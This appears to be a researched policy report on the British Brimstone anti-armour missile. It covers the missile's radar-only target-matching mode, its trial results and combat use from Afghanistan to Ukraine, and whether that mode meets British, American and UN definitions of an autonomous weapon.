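# The Brimstone missile and the debate over autonomous weapons

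## What Brimstone is and how it finds a target by itself

Brimstone is a British missile for destroying tanks and other armoured vehicles from the air. The European arms company MBDA makes it, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) has had it in service since 2005. Its planners had Soviet tank columns in mind, but one of its modes has made it a subject of the argument about "killer robots". In that mode the crew mark out a piece of ground, launch the missile and turn away. The missile flies to the area, searches it by radar and attacks a vehicle whose radar return fits a stored pattern, without anyone having to pick out that particular vehicle. Governments and campaigners have argued for years over rules for autonomous weapons, most commonly defined as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Brimstone arguably fits this definition, and how well it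 fits depends on what the crew fix before launch and what they leave to the missile.

### The requirement

From 1973 the RAF attacked armour with the BL755, a cluster bomb that scattered bomblets over a patch of ground. To drop it, a pilot had to fly low and close to the vehicles and the anti-aircraft guns travelling with them. In its history of the missile, the British website Think Defence traces Brimstone to Staff Requirement (Air) 1238, which the Ministry of Defence endorsed in 1981 as the route to a replacement for the BL755. RAF analysts expected the Warsaw Pact to outnumber NATO so heavily, and a war to end so quickly, that no new aircraft or crews would arrive in time. The same aircraft would have to fly repeated missions, so getting them home mattered as much as destroying tanks. This pushed the design towards autonomy, because a crew cannot turn for home at launch if they must watch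 the target until impact.

*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by the weapons leader of the RAF's 31 Squadron, says the missile should leave the crew as little to do as possible. It should be fire-and-forget, meaning that it guides itself after launch with no further input from the crew. It should also work in any weather, day or night, and be able to destroy several vehicles in one pass. Mulholland quotes Air Chief Marshal Sir Jock Stirrup, who recalled a time when it would have taken 21 Jaguar bombers to destroy one Soviet tank, and reckoned that a single aircraft with Brimstone could now destroy a dozen. The comparison is promotional, but it reflects the project's aim of destroying more tanks with fewer aircraft.

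As the Cold War ended, the government stopped funding Brimstone in 1990. It reissued the requirement in 1992 after the Gulf War, in which Iraqi air defences had shot down RAF Tornados. The government asked for a completely autonomous weapon, so GEC-Marconi, the firm behind Brimstone, did not have to argue for self-targeting. A rival bid from Hunting Engineering also offered autonomy, using a dispenser of submunitions that would scan the ground with radar and infrared sensors as they came down. GEC-Marconi won the contract in November 1996, and its missile business later became part of MBDA. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes the subsequent delays to upgrades of the guidance software and of the Tornado. The missile entered service on 31 March 2005, against an original forecast of 2001.

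### A radar-only attack from launch to impact

The original, single-mode Brimstone is 1.8 m long and weighs about 50 kg. Each launcher holds three, and a Tornado could carry twelve. The missile finds targets only with its seeker, a millimetre-wave radar in the nose. The radar works at 94 GHz, a wavelength of about 3 mm, while most aircraft radars use waves of a few centimetres. Shorter waves let a small antenna form a narrow beam and pick out enough detail to tell one type of vehicle from another. Unlike a camera, the radar also works through cloud and smoke.

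According to Mulholland, an attack in radar-only mode begins with the target's latitude, longitude and altitude, the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself, and an attack mode. The position may come from the crew's sensors or from someone else, such as a drone operator or a team on the ground. In what the RAF calls an indirect attack, the target is out of sight of the aircraft. In a direct attack, the pilot picks out the target through the aircraft's sight before launch, but the missile still has to find it by radar.

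After launch, the rocket motor takes the missile past the speed of sound, and the missile climbs or descends to its cruising height. Until it reaches the start-search point, the missile steers by autopilot and inertial navigation, which calculates its position from its accelerations, and the seeker does not look for targets. Think Defence explains that this delay lets the crew send the missile over friendly troops without it searching for targets among them. The start and stop distances also bound the search area, the ground within which the missile may look for and accept a target, which CSIS calls by the military term "kill box".

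At the start-search point, the missile begins searching with its radar. Mulholland calls the radar a "push-broom" because it covers a strip across the line of flight, and the missile's motion pushes that strip forward over the ground. Software compares the returns with a library of target signatures, which are stored patterns of how particular vehicles appear to the radar. According to Think Defence, the software can distinguish a tank from a truck, a building, a tree or a mobile missile launcher, and it rejects whatever falls outside its set parameters. The signatures and parameters make up the missile's target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a valid target. When there is a match, the seeker locks on and follows the vehicle, the software selects the point of impact that suits that type of vehicle, and the missile steers into it. If the search ends without a match, the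 missile flies on to the self-destruct distance and blows itself up.

Brimstone matches a radar signature to a type of object, which does not establish that the object is a military target. A T-72 has the same signature whoever owns it, even after its crew have fled. Defense Update's *Brimstone Anti Armor Missile*, written before the missile entered service, says the design ignores civilian vehicles. This is believable as a statement of intent, since a family car and a battle tank differ greatly in size and shape, but it becomes harder to believe as the list of targets grows. Think Defence reports that when MBDA and Boeing fired Brimstone from an Apache helicopter in 2016, the targets were main battle tanks and pickup trucks. The firings included both laser-guided and radar-only shots, and the account does not make clear which were aimed at the trucks. But a radar signature cannot distinguish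 a fighter's pickup from a farmer's pickup of the same type, unless a gun on the back changes the return.

### How a salvo divides its targets

Destroying several targets in one pass requires several missiles in the air at once. A dozen missiles following the same rule would tend to attack the same tank, a problem the attack mode addresses.

In a point attack, the simplest kind, the crew choose how many missiles to send, and all of them search the same area. A column attack uses three or six missiles against vehicles strung out along a road. Each missile engages what Mulholland calls the "nth target" in the line, where n depends on the number of missiles and the order of release, so that each takes a different place in the line. An area attack uses three to twelve missiles from up to four launchers. Each missile calculates its own search area from the target position the crew entered, its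 launcher number and its place in the release order, so the missiles search separate patches of ground.

All the inputs to these rules exist at launch so, on the published account, the missiles don't need to exchange anything in flight. It also follows that the crew choose a group of vehicles and a number of missiles, while the counting determines which missile hits which vehicle. Suppose three missiles are fired at a column of five tanks and set to hit the first, second and third. If the leading tank turns off the road before the radar arrives, the third missile hits what had been the fourth tank. This hardly matters to a commander who wants the whole column destroyed. It matters much more if the software has wrongly counted a lorry carrying a family as the fourth tank, because the missile would then hit a vehicle that no one in the aircraft had chosen or known was next in line.

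### The scene at launch and the scene at impact

The flight time makes this worse. A missile launched from 20 km away at an average speed of 450 m/s takes about 44 seconds to arrive, and a vehicle moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers almost 900 m in that time. These are round numbers for illustration, because the Ministry of Defence keeps the true range secret and the missile's speed changes during the flight. CSIS gives a range of 8 to 20 km for the original missile. Even if the missile could hold Mach 1.8, the maximum speed Think Defence gives, for the whole 20 km, the vehicle would travel about 650 m. If the missile were launched from 8 km away at 450 m/s, the vehicle would travel about 360 m.

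So by the time the seeker looks at the scene, the vehicles are no longer arranged as they were when someone judged it before launch. A bus that was 800 m outside the search area at launch can be inside it when the radar starts searching. In an indirect attack, the crew's information is even older, because someone had to observe the target, report it and wait for the data to reach the missile. If that takes five minutes, a vehicle moving at the same 20 m/s travels 6 km.

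The crew also could not easily change their minds after launching the original missile. Army Technology, a trade website, describes it as needing no further interaction from the aircraft once fired. Defense Update described target data reaching the missile by data link during flight, but Mulholland, after the missile had entered service, listed a data link among future improvements. This report follows Mulholland, whose account is later and more direct.

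The crew can allow for the target's movement in advance by adjusting the size of the search area. A wide area keeps a moving column inside it but also takes in more of whatever else is on the road. Narrowing it reduces the number of bystanders inside but makes it more likely that the missile will find nothing and destroy itself. A wide area would have been an easy choice against a Soviet tank division on the move with little else nearby.

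### Whether the seeker is "AI"

Some descriptions of Brimstone call its seeker artificial intelligence. Artificial Weapons' *Brimstone 3 (AI Seeker)*, an entry in an anonymous online catalogue, credits the newest version with "AI target discrimination". The entry deserves little weight because it dates that version to 2016, the year its predecessor, Brimstone 2, entered service.

The better sources point to a technique older than AI. GEC-Marconi designed the missile in the 1990s and first fired one in August 1999. CSIS describes target recognition algorithms, Mulholland describes detection and classification in real time, and Think Defence describes a comparison with a library of known targets. The manufacturer's own datasheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), does not use the term AI, even though arms companies had strong commercial reasons to use it by then. None of these sources mentions software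 that learned its categories from examples, which is what most people now mean by AI. Signature matching is the accurate name for what the original missile does. Some doubt remains about the newest version, which has more memory and processing power and which MBDA intends to develop further through software. Its recognition software may well differ from that of 2005, but the only evidence for calling it AI is a label in a catalogue.

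### What the trials measured

In 2005 the RAF tested the missile at China Lake, a US Navy range in California. Think Defence reports 30 hits from 31 missiles. Mulholland and *Brimstone Completes Operational Testing With a Flurry of Strikes* (2005), a release from the American subcontractor Boeing, both report 21 hits from 22. These two accounts are the closest to the trials, so their figures are probably the ones to use for the RAF's own evaluation, though the hit rate is above 95 per cent on either count. The targets, some of them moving, included T-72 and M60 tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers. The crews fired single missiles and salvoes of up to six.

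This is a good hit rate against proper targets, although 21 hits in only 22 shots would be statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 77 per cent. It does not measure how often the missile would attack something it should leave alone. None of the three accounts mentions a bus, a lorry or a tractor among the tanks, and if there were no such vehicles on the range, the missile had no opportunity to make that kind of mistake.

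Including a few civilian lorries would not have settled the matter either. If a missile searched an area with 30 of them, one after another, and attacked none, the true rate of false matches could still be close to one in ten at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to one in a hundred takes about 300 lorries and no errors. The RAF may have done this work in simulation or with captive seekers and kept the results to itself, as air forces do. Outsiders have only the hit rate, which doesn't measure how well the radar-only mode protects civilians.

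Think Defence says that crews in the 2005 trials designated their targets either by eye, through the head-up display, or with a targeting pod. Those shots started with a person looking at the right vehicle. The seeker has to do more in an indirect attack, on a position that someone else reported some minutes ago. The public results do not report the two kinds of attack separately.

A later test at sea produced the only published result with bystanders near the targets. On 29 May 2013, a launcher fired three radar-only missiles in under a second at a mock formation of five small attack boats, according to Al Defaiya's *MBDA’s Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple Attack Craft* (2013). MBDA, quoted by Think Defence, said the missiles destroyed three vessels, one of them moving, inside a kill box and did no damage to neutral vessels nearby. It is unclear from this account why the neutral vessels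 survived. If they were outside the box, the crew's settings protected them, not the seeker's ability to tell one boat from another. The test also gave only three chances for a missile to hit the wrong vessel.

### The current missile

In 2008 the RAF introduced a dual-mode Brimstone, which added laser guidance because rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan called for a person to keep control of the aim. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground holds a laser spot on the chosen target, and the seeker homes in on the reflected light. The new seeker kept the radar, and the crew can still select the radar-only mode from the cockpit. According to Think Defence, each version of Brimstone has added capabilities without removing any.

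MBDA's datasheet lists three modes for the current missile. Mode 1 uses laser guidance alone, for stationary targets that return little or no radar signal. Mode 2 combines laser and radar, for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. CSIS describes a 2013 test in which a Brimstone 2 used its laser seeker to pick up a vehicle moving at 70 mph, then switched to radar for the final approach. A person had therefore indicated the target, and the radar only had to track it. The datasheet describes Mode 3 only as "Fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement", which is a newer name for the radar-only mode. It does not explain how the missile chooses among the vehicles it finds, or what it does when one of them is civilian.

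Brimstone 3, the newest version, came out of a £400 million programme to put the accumulated upgrades into new production and replace obsolete parts (Molinelli, *Next steps for BRIMSTONE 3, SPEAR 3 and SEA VENOM*, 2025). It has been late on both aircraft meant to carry it. In April 2025 the defence minister Maria Eagle expected it on the RAF's Protector drone by the end of that year and on the Typhoon fighter by the end of 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Guided Weapons*, 2025). Testing in the United States and Britain continued until August 2026, and in October another minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that the missile had been cleared for operational use on Protector (Allison, *Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone*, 2026). Pollard has since put the Typhoon back to 2027, saying that operational priorities had moved to the drone (Libertad Digital, *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración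 del nuevo misil Brimstone 3*, 2026).

Protector is a remotely piloted aircraft, of which Britain has ordered sixteen. Each can carry up to eighteen Brimstones, according to Think Defence. Its crew sit on the ground, out of reach of the anti-aircraft guns that made launching and turning away attractive in 1981. But the aircraft is still worth protecting, and the wish to hit many vehicles at once remains. In his October answer, Pollard cleared the missile for the drone without distinguishing between the missile's modes.

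## Where the autonomous mode was refused and where it was used

Clearing a missile for an aircraft only makes its modes available. Whether a crew may use the radar-only mode on a given day depends on the rules of engagement, a force's orders on when and how its members may use weapons. British crews have carried Brimstone over Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Syria since 2008, and Britain has supplied it to Ukraine since 2022. There is good public evidence of only one radar-only attack on an enemy, in southern Libya in September 2011.

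### Afghanistan

By 2007 the RAF had an advanced anti-tank missile, the single-mode Brimstone, that it could not use in Afghanistan. Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, a policy brief from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, explains that the rules of engagement there required a person to monitor each attack until the missile hit. After launch, the crew could watch the target area but could not redirect the missile or call it off. Britain keeps its rules of engagement secret, and Marsh relies on a trade-press article for this account. Think Defence gives much the same account, so there is little doubt that the restriction existed, but its exact wording is uncertain. The wording matters because a rule that someone must watch an attack is much weaker than a rule that someone must be able to stop it.

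Besides the rules, the missile's design was an obstacle. According to Think Defence, British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan lacked a small guided weapon for buildings and other unarmoured targets. They had the American Maverick missile, but its warhead was very large. The original Brimstone did not fill the gap, because its designers had built it to find armour, and the Taliban fought on foot and from motorbikes and ordinary pickups. Even under looser rules, a missile sent to search an Afghan valley would have had very little enemy armour to find. Afghanistan is therefore weaker evidence about commanders' attitude to autonomy than it first appears, because the mode they turned down would have been close to useless there anyway.

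Alenia Marconi Systems, then responsible for Brimstone, had suggested a laser-guided version to the Ministry of Defence in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up. In 2007 the ministry revived the idea as an urgent operational requirement, a fast-track process for buying equipment needed in a current war, and issued the development contract on 10 August. Engineers fitted the new seeker to existing missiles and changed the software. Trials finished in November 2008, and 9 Squadron received the dual-mode missile in December.

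The dual-mode version, which put a person back in control of the aim, added little to the cost of the programme. A minister told Parliament in 2010 that developing it had cost about £10 million, less than 3 per cent of the £370 million spent developing the original. Converting each missile took six to nine months and cost £35,000 to £45,000. CSIS counts 300 conversions under the 2007 requirement, which at those prices would have cost between £10.5 million and £13.5 million.

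A Tornado first carried the new version on operations over Iraq on 18 December 2008, but its crew fired nothing. A crew member, Flight Lieutenant James Heeps, said afterwards that a Tornado could now report to a joint terminal attack controller (a specialist who directs air strikes, usually from the ground) with weapons for any likely target, including people, buildings and fast-moving vehicles. According to CSIS, the RAF first fired a Brimstone in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009. In attacks of this kind, a controller or the crew chose the target and marked it with the laser.

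There is fairly good evidence that crews did not use Brimstone's radar-only mode in Afghanistan. The Ministry of Defence stated in 2011 that crews there had fired the missiles one at a time, using laser guidance.

### Laser-guided attacks in Libya

In March 2011 Britain joined the air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya, under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians. Gaddafi had tanks, so the original missile finally had the kind of enemy it was designed to fight, but for almost six months the RAF fired the laser-guided version instead. In her chapter on the British campaign in a history published by the RAND Corporation, Christina Goulter calls the laser-guided version the Tornado crews' "weapon of choice", in a passage that MBDA reprints.

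Some of the attacks show why. On 24 May a single dual-mode missile destroyed a coastal radar station at Brega and left the building next to it standing. On 2 July another hit a T-55 tank whose crew had driven it into a narrow alley in the Djebel Nafusa highlands, without damaging the buildings around it. (CSIS reports several tanks in the alley, but Goulter and Think Defence both report one.) On 1 September, near Bani Walid, a crew fired at a fast-moving pickup truck because they had seen a large rocket pod on it. A radar search for pickups might well have found that truck, but it would also have found pickups belonging to other people.

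AIN's *Vital Role for British Airpower over Libya* (2011), an account of the campaign in the aviation trade press, adds that crews who doubted whether a target met the rules of engagement could consult NATO's air operations centre in Italy in real time. Such a conversation is useful before any launch, and with laser guidance it can also matter afterwards, because the person aiming the laser can still move the spot.

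### The salvo at Sebha

The exception came near Sebha, a town about 400 miles south of Tripoli. On 13 September an RAF patrol found armoured vehicles dug in near the town and destroyed three of them, as the ministry reported the next day in *RAF Tornados destroy former regime vehicles in Libya* (2011). On 14 September Tornados flying from Britain fired Storm Shadow cruise missiles at targets in and around Sebha, including a military vehicle depot. At dawn on 15 September two more Tornados arrived from their base in southern Italy and fired a salvo of radar-only Brimstones.

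The ministry described the attack on 16 September in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*. Its spokesman, Major General Nick Pope, said the aircraft had gone to Sebha after reports that Gaddafi's troops were shelling civilians, and that NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles there. He called the attack the first use of the salvo technique in action, with "some two-dozen missiles fired". Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. Pope thought the missiles had most likely destroyed or badly damaged others, but the assessment was unfinished.

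Later accounts differ on how many missiles the two Tornados fired. Marsh gives 24, while Think Defence gives 22, including a full load of 12 from one aircraft. AIN reports that each Tornado carried 12. The most likely explanation is that the pair took off with 24 and fired 22, Pope rounded this to two dozen, and Marsh took the rounded figure as exact.

The disagreement about the target matters more. Marsh describes a moving convoy and cites the ministry's release, but Pope spoke only of a concentration of vehicles. AIN reports that the Tornados fired into a compound at a tank park that commanders had approved for attack. The target probably was a tank park, because AIN's report appeared two months after the event and drew on senior officers. A convoy shares roads with civilians and can travel most of a kilometre while the missile is in the air. Parked tanks stay where the last reconnaissance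 flight saw them, and most of the vehicles around them in a military compound are also military. The claim that Brimstone picked tanks out of moving traffic at Sebha relies on a detail that the ministry never gave.

Before they fired, the crews knew where the vehicles were and what kind they were, and they had good reason to believe they knew whose they were, since another RAF patrol had been over the area two days earlier. Commanders chose the place and the class of target. The crews set the search area and released the missiles, and the missiles' software determined which vehicle each one hit. The ministry has not said whether the crews looked at the compound through a targeting pod just before launch, how large an area they let the missiles search, or how far it was from the nearest houses. The town was close enough for Gaddafi's troops to shell it.

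Using the radar was also practical because a salvo could arrive almost at once, whereas each laser spot guides only one missile at a time. If each of two Tornados had guided 11 missiles one after another from 20 km, at about 44 seconds a flight, the attack would have lasted about eight minutes, long enough for many of the tank crews to drive away or run. A shortage of the laser-guided version may also have influenced the decision at Sebha, since RAF stocks had fallen to single figures at one point in the campaign while the older missiles sat unused. This is only a guess, as nobody has published a link between the two.

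The salvo provides little evidence of how well the mode performed. The 22 missiles left seven or eight vehicles burning, so the public cannot check the results of at least 14 missiles. Many of these may have hit, because Brimstone's warhead is small and a wrecked tank does not always burn. Two missiles may have struck the same vehicle. Others may have found no target and destroyed themselves. CSIS records that nobody reported collateral damage, which is mildly reassuring. But Gaddafi's troops held the ground, and NATO depended largely on what it could see from the air to learn what had happened in the compound.

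### What the 98 per cent measures

Brimstone's reputation owes much to its hit rate in Libya, which CSIS puts at over 98 per cent. MBDA quotes Goulter as saying that almost 99 per cent of the missiles hit their intended targets. Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Dalton, then head of the RAF, told a parliamentary committee after the campaign that the missile had performed "exactly as per the textbook".

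These figures cover all the Brimstones fired in the campaign, nearly all of which were laser-guided, so they are very weak evidence of how accurate the radar-only mode was. Suppose the RAF fired 300 in total, 22 of them at Sebha. If five of the 22 had missed and every laser-guided missile had hit, the overall hit rate would still be 98.3 per cent, while the rate for the radar-only mode would be 77 per cent.

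The figures are also hard to reconcile with what the ministry published about Sebha. If the RAF had counted those 14 missiles as misses, it would have needed to fire at least 700 Brimstones in Libya to keep its average at 98 per cent. That is not credible, because the manufacturer did not deliver the 500th dual-mode missile until February 2012, after the war had ended. The RAF either left the salvo out of its figure or counted most of those missiles as hits on evidence it has not released.

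A "hit" means something different in each mode. With laser guidance, a person marks the target, so a hit confirms that the missile struck the object that person chose. In radar-only mode, no one selects a specific object, so hitting any vehicle of the right type inside the search area counts.

### Iraq and Syria

The RAF used Brimstone again from 2014 in its campaign against Islamic State. In an answer to an MP, reproduced by UK Defence Journal, the defence minister Mike Penning said that 230 of the missiles were fired in Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and 16 September 2016, at an estimated cost of £18.7 million, or about £81,000 each. He did not say how the missiles were guided.

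UKPOL's *Emily Thornberry* (2016) reprints figures from an earlier answer by another minister, Penny Mordaunt, who listed 117 "Dual Mode Seeker Brimstone" missiles fired in Iraq and nine in Syria up to 24 January 2016. *Improved Brimstone missile enters service with RAF*, the ministry's announcement of the successor, Brimstone 2, also names the dual-mode missile as the one in action. Brimstone 2 joined the Tornado force in July 2016, so a few of the last missiles in Penning's total could have been of the newer type. Both versions offer laser and radar-only modes, so the version fired does not show how the crew guided it.

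The circumstances strongly suggest laser guidance. Islamic State drove pickups, which were common in the region, and armoured vehicles captured from the Iraqi and Syrian armies. Britain was supporting Iraqi forces on the ground, and radar cannot distinguish an Iraqi army vehicle from an identical one that Islamic State has captured. Later in the campaign, when the Typhoon took over from the Tornado, Janes (2019) described a video of preparations for the Typhoon's first operational sortie with Brimstone, in which the aircraft also carried a laser designation pod. This shows only that the crew could have used a laser, since Typhoons also needed the pod for bombs. People almost certainly chose the individual targets in this campaign, but this is an inference from the published record, and no minister's answer confirms it.

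The RAF was still testing the radar-only mode in February 2016, during the campaign and more than four years after its only known use of the mode in war. Its test squadron fired 11 Brimstone 2 missiles at China Lake in California, and a company spokesman said that some of the shots had used radar alone. Ten of the missiles hit, and the other missed because it was fired at very short range and had too little time to find its target.

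### Ukraine

Britain was already negotiating with Ukraine over a naval version of Brimstone in October 2021. After Russia's full-scale invasion the following February, it looked for a way to use the missile on land. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said on 19 April 2022 that his government was considering whether it could mount Brimstones on the backs of vehicles. Within weeks, footage showed a truck launching them from what appeared to be the frame and three-missile launcher that engineers had used in trials. The government confirmed in July that it had supplied Brimstone and the naval version, and film from the forces broadcaster BFBS in October confirmed deliveries of Brimstone 2. Britain promised 600 more missiles in January 2023 and nearly 100 in July 2024.

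Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, told *The Telegraph* that Brimstone was the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon yet seen in the war. RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* includes the remark. He described a missile that hunts for vehicles in an assigned area, which fits the radar-only mode. He also said the missiles communicate with one another to avoid attacking the same target. This does not match the RAF's briefing on the original missile, in which settings fixed at launch divide up the targets.

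Bronk was describing what the missile can do, and he cited no attack in which Ukrainian soldiers had used it that way. His remarks do contain a clue to whether they did. *The Telegraph* reported that experts believed Britain had sent "Brimstone One", the first variant. If that means the single-mode missile, the soldiers could only have used it that way, because it has no laser seeker and has to use its radar. But people also use the name loosely for every version before Brimstone 2, including the dual-mode one, and Bronk's remarks don't make clear which he meant.

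Truck crews have good reasons to prefer the radar. They sit kilometres from targets they cannot see, and laser guidance would need a drone or a forward observer to keep a laser spot on the target. In the spring of 2022 they also faced long columns of Russian armour, about as close as anyone has come to the war the RAF had in mind when it wrote its 1981 requirement. But both armies drove T-72s, so if the search area strayed over the front line, the missile could have hit Ukrainian tanks. It seems more likely than not that Ukrainian crews have fired Brimstone in radar-only mode at some point. The published footage cannot confirm it, since a launch looks the same in either mode. Think Defence's history of the missile, updated on 30 November 2026, still gives no guidance mode for any Ukrainian attack.

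### When commanders accept the mode

Strict rules of engagement do not always exclude the radar-only mode. In Libya, commanders approved the salvo even though AIN describes the rules there as rigorous and the campaign's stated purpose was to protect civilians. The same air force was using the laser against single vehicles in towns that week.

The target set Sebha apart. The vehicles stood together in a place that NATO had already identified as military, and there were too many for two crews to attack quickly by laser. Commanders wanted all the armour there destroyed, so it hardly mattered which tank each missile selected. A person chose the target at Bani Walid, where it mattered a great deal which pickup the missile hit.

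One confirmed attack is weak evidence for a general rule, and the air force that carried it out was fighting a distant war in which it could wait for a suitable target. Ukraine is fighting for its survival and has less time to study each target. If records eventually emerge of its crews firing radar-only missiles at moving columns on public roads, the caution at Sebha will look like a British habit that other armies with the same missile may not share.

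## Does Brimstone meet the definitions of an autonomous weapon?

International forums still have no common definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Brimstone falls outside all the main proposed definitions when someone holds a laser spot on the target, because a person has chosen the object it will hit. The dispute is about its radar-only mode, which appears to meet the definitions that campaigners and a UN expert put forward in 2012 and 2013, but not the one that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2011. Under American policy, whether it qualifies in this mode depends on what the crew knew before they fired.

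### After launch

The simplest test is the common definition, which Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used in 2013. A weapon meets it if no operator has to intervene again once someone has activated the weapon. Heyns added that the important element was an autonomous "choice" of target. Radar-only Brimstone fits, since the crew do nothing more after launch and the software settles which vehicle the missile hits. Comparing radar returns with a stored library can count as a choice even though it is mechanical, because Heyns put the word in quotation marks, and a test that excluded mechanical choices would have excluded more or less every weapon that existed in 2013.

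The roboticist Noel Sharkey gave a stricter definition in 2012. It describes a robot that operates in an open and unstructured environment and uses sensor information to move, select targets and fire, all without human supervision. Brimstone does each of these things, if exploding against a vehicle counts as firing. Only the environment condition is in doubt, because a public road is open and unstructured but a fenced tank park is much less so.

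*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, describes a robot that can select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Taken literally, this excludes Brimstone, because the crew enter a position, the search distances and an attack mode. It also excludes any weapon that a soldier has to switch on, so Human Rights Watch presumably meant input after the weapon is switched on. The report also refers to Sharkey's definition and describes weapons that would identify targets and trigger themselves, which fits Brimstone well.

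The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used a definition that leaves less to interpret. Under this definition, quoted in *Killer robots*, a briefing for the United Nations Association – UK (Donaldson, Carver and Allde, 2018), a weapon is autonomous if it has autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting targets (including searching for, identifying and tracking them) and attacking them. In radar-only mode, Brimstone does all of this without human help from the start-search point onwards.

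The RAF called Brimstone "fully autonomous" in a booklet on its aircraft and weapons, which Marsh quotes and dates to 2007. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites the same page but dates the booklet to 2003. Both dates are earlier than the laser-guided version, so the booklet describes the radar-only missile.

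The RAF's use of the word "autonomous" is weak evidence that Brimstone meets the definitions. As SIPRI explains, missile engineers call a weapon autonomous if it finds its assigned target by itself, which is a much lower standard than the one used in the debate over autonomous weapons. The RAF also says that the missile rejects cars, buses and buildings until it finds a valid target. This is stronger evidence, because a missile that does this is selecting targets.

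### The British test of "higher level intent"

In its 2011 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for far more advanced systems. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and would "in effect, be self-aware". If a commander told such a system to stop the shelling of a town, it would work out whether to attack the guns, block their ammunition or leave them alone because the gunners were already packing up. Brimstone falls well short of this definition because it needs to be given an area and a set of target signatures, and cannot interpret the purpose of the attack.

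The ministry was less certain than this suggests. Marsh found that the same document describes Brimstone as "probably" achieving a degree of autonomous operation in certain environments. The Royal Aeronautical Society's Air Power Group briefly considered the missile in 2013 and concluded that it did not meet the armed forces' definition, but did not comment on the wider debate.

Sharkey objected that no machine had human-like understanding or was likely to have it in the foreseeable future. Under the ministry's definition, Britain could field weapons that moved, found targets and fired at them, and still say it had no autonomous weapons. Marsh adds that the threshold is perverse. Campaigners fear robots because robots cannot make the ethical judgements that people make in context. A machine that understood its commander's intent as well as a person does could presumably make some of those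 judgements. A ban built on the British definition would therefore cover the machines best able to tell a tank crew from a family, but not simpler ones.

The ministry kept the idea in its 2017 doctrine. Donaldson and colleagues report that in April 2018 a parliamentary committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments, and that the government replied in June that it had no plans to change it. But the ministry later withdrew that doctrine, according to *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, gave to a parliamentary inquiry in 2023. The withdrawal removed the clearest official ground for saying that Brimstone is not autonomous. Watts urged the government to align its definition with the American one.

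### The American test and two uses of one missile

The United States set out its policy in Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's current *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon almost word for word as in the definition that Heyns used. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the 2012 and 2023 versions and found that the new one drops "human" before "operator", but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

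The Pentagon can still reach a different answer from Heyns because it has a second category, semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive includes fire-and-forget missiles in this category if their users rely on tactics that maximise the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are the selected ones. Under the glossary's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not.

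Suppose a crew uses a targeting pod to watch six enemy tanks on a desert road with no other traffic. They set a narrow search area around the stretch of road where the tanks will be when the missiles arrive, and fire six radar-only Brimstones. No person decides which missile hits which tank. This is still semi-autonomous use, because the crew chose a particular formation and took care that the missiles would find nothing else.

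The next day the same crew hear that an enemy brigade is expected to withdraw through a valley. They cannot see any tanks, but they set the search area over the valley, load the same signatures and fire six more missiles, which will attack any tanks they find there. This time the crew have selected only a place and a type of vehicle. The glossary does not count choosing a type as selecting a target, so in this case the missile is an autonomous weapon.

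The same missile can fall into different categories depending on what the crew had seen and how tightly they drew the search area, so an engineer could not classify it by taking it apart.

The category determines which procurement rules apply under the US directive, which does not bind Britain. The directive exempts weapons that an operator guides by laser. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids extra review by senior officials only if it has no mode that its users intend to work autonomously. If the US military bought Brimstone for attacks like the one in the valley, three senior officials would have to approve it before it entered service, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the review for an urgent need. The ordinary procurement rules would be enough if the military bought it only for use against convoys that crews had already identified.

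The salvo near Sebha in 2011, the only confirmed radar-only attack on an enemy, was the use of an autonomous weapon by Heyns's definition. It probably counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rules, because the crews fired at armour that NATO had already located. Some doubt remains because the Ministry of Defence has not disclosed how large an area the missiles searched.

The directive leaves many cases between the convoy and the valley unsettled. For example, if a ground team reported the six tanks five minutes before launch and the crew never saw them, tanks moving at 20 m/s could be almost 7 km from the reported position by the end of a 44-second flight. If they could have gone in any direction, they might be anywhere in a circle of about 150 square kilometres. Had the crew been watching them at launch, the circle would cover about 2.4 square kilometres. Someone did select a particular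 formation, but a search area wide enough to be sure of containing it may well contain other tanks too. The directive sets no minimum probability that the seeker will find only the selected group. Read literally, it calls for crews to maximise that probability, but even the maximum could be low.

The Pentagon may change the directive's wording soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons, which would not affect Brimstone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, is more relevant here because it questions whether the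 present categories are precise enough for different kinds of target group.

### Whether a missile extends a human decision

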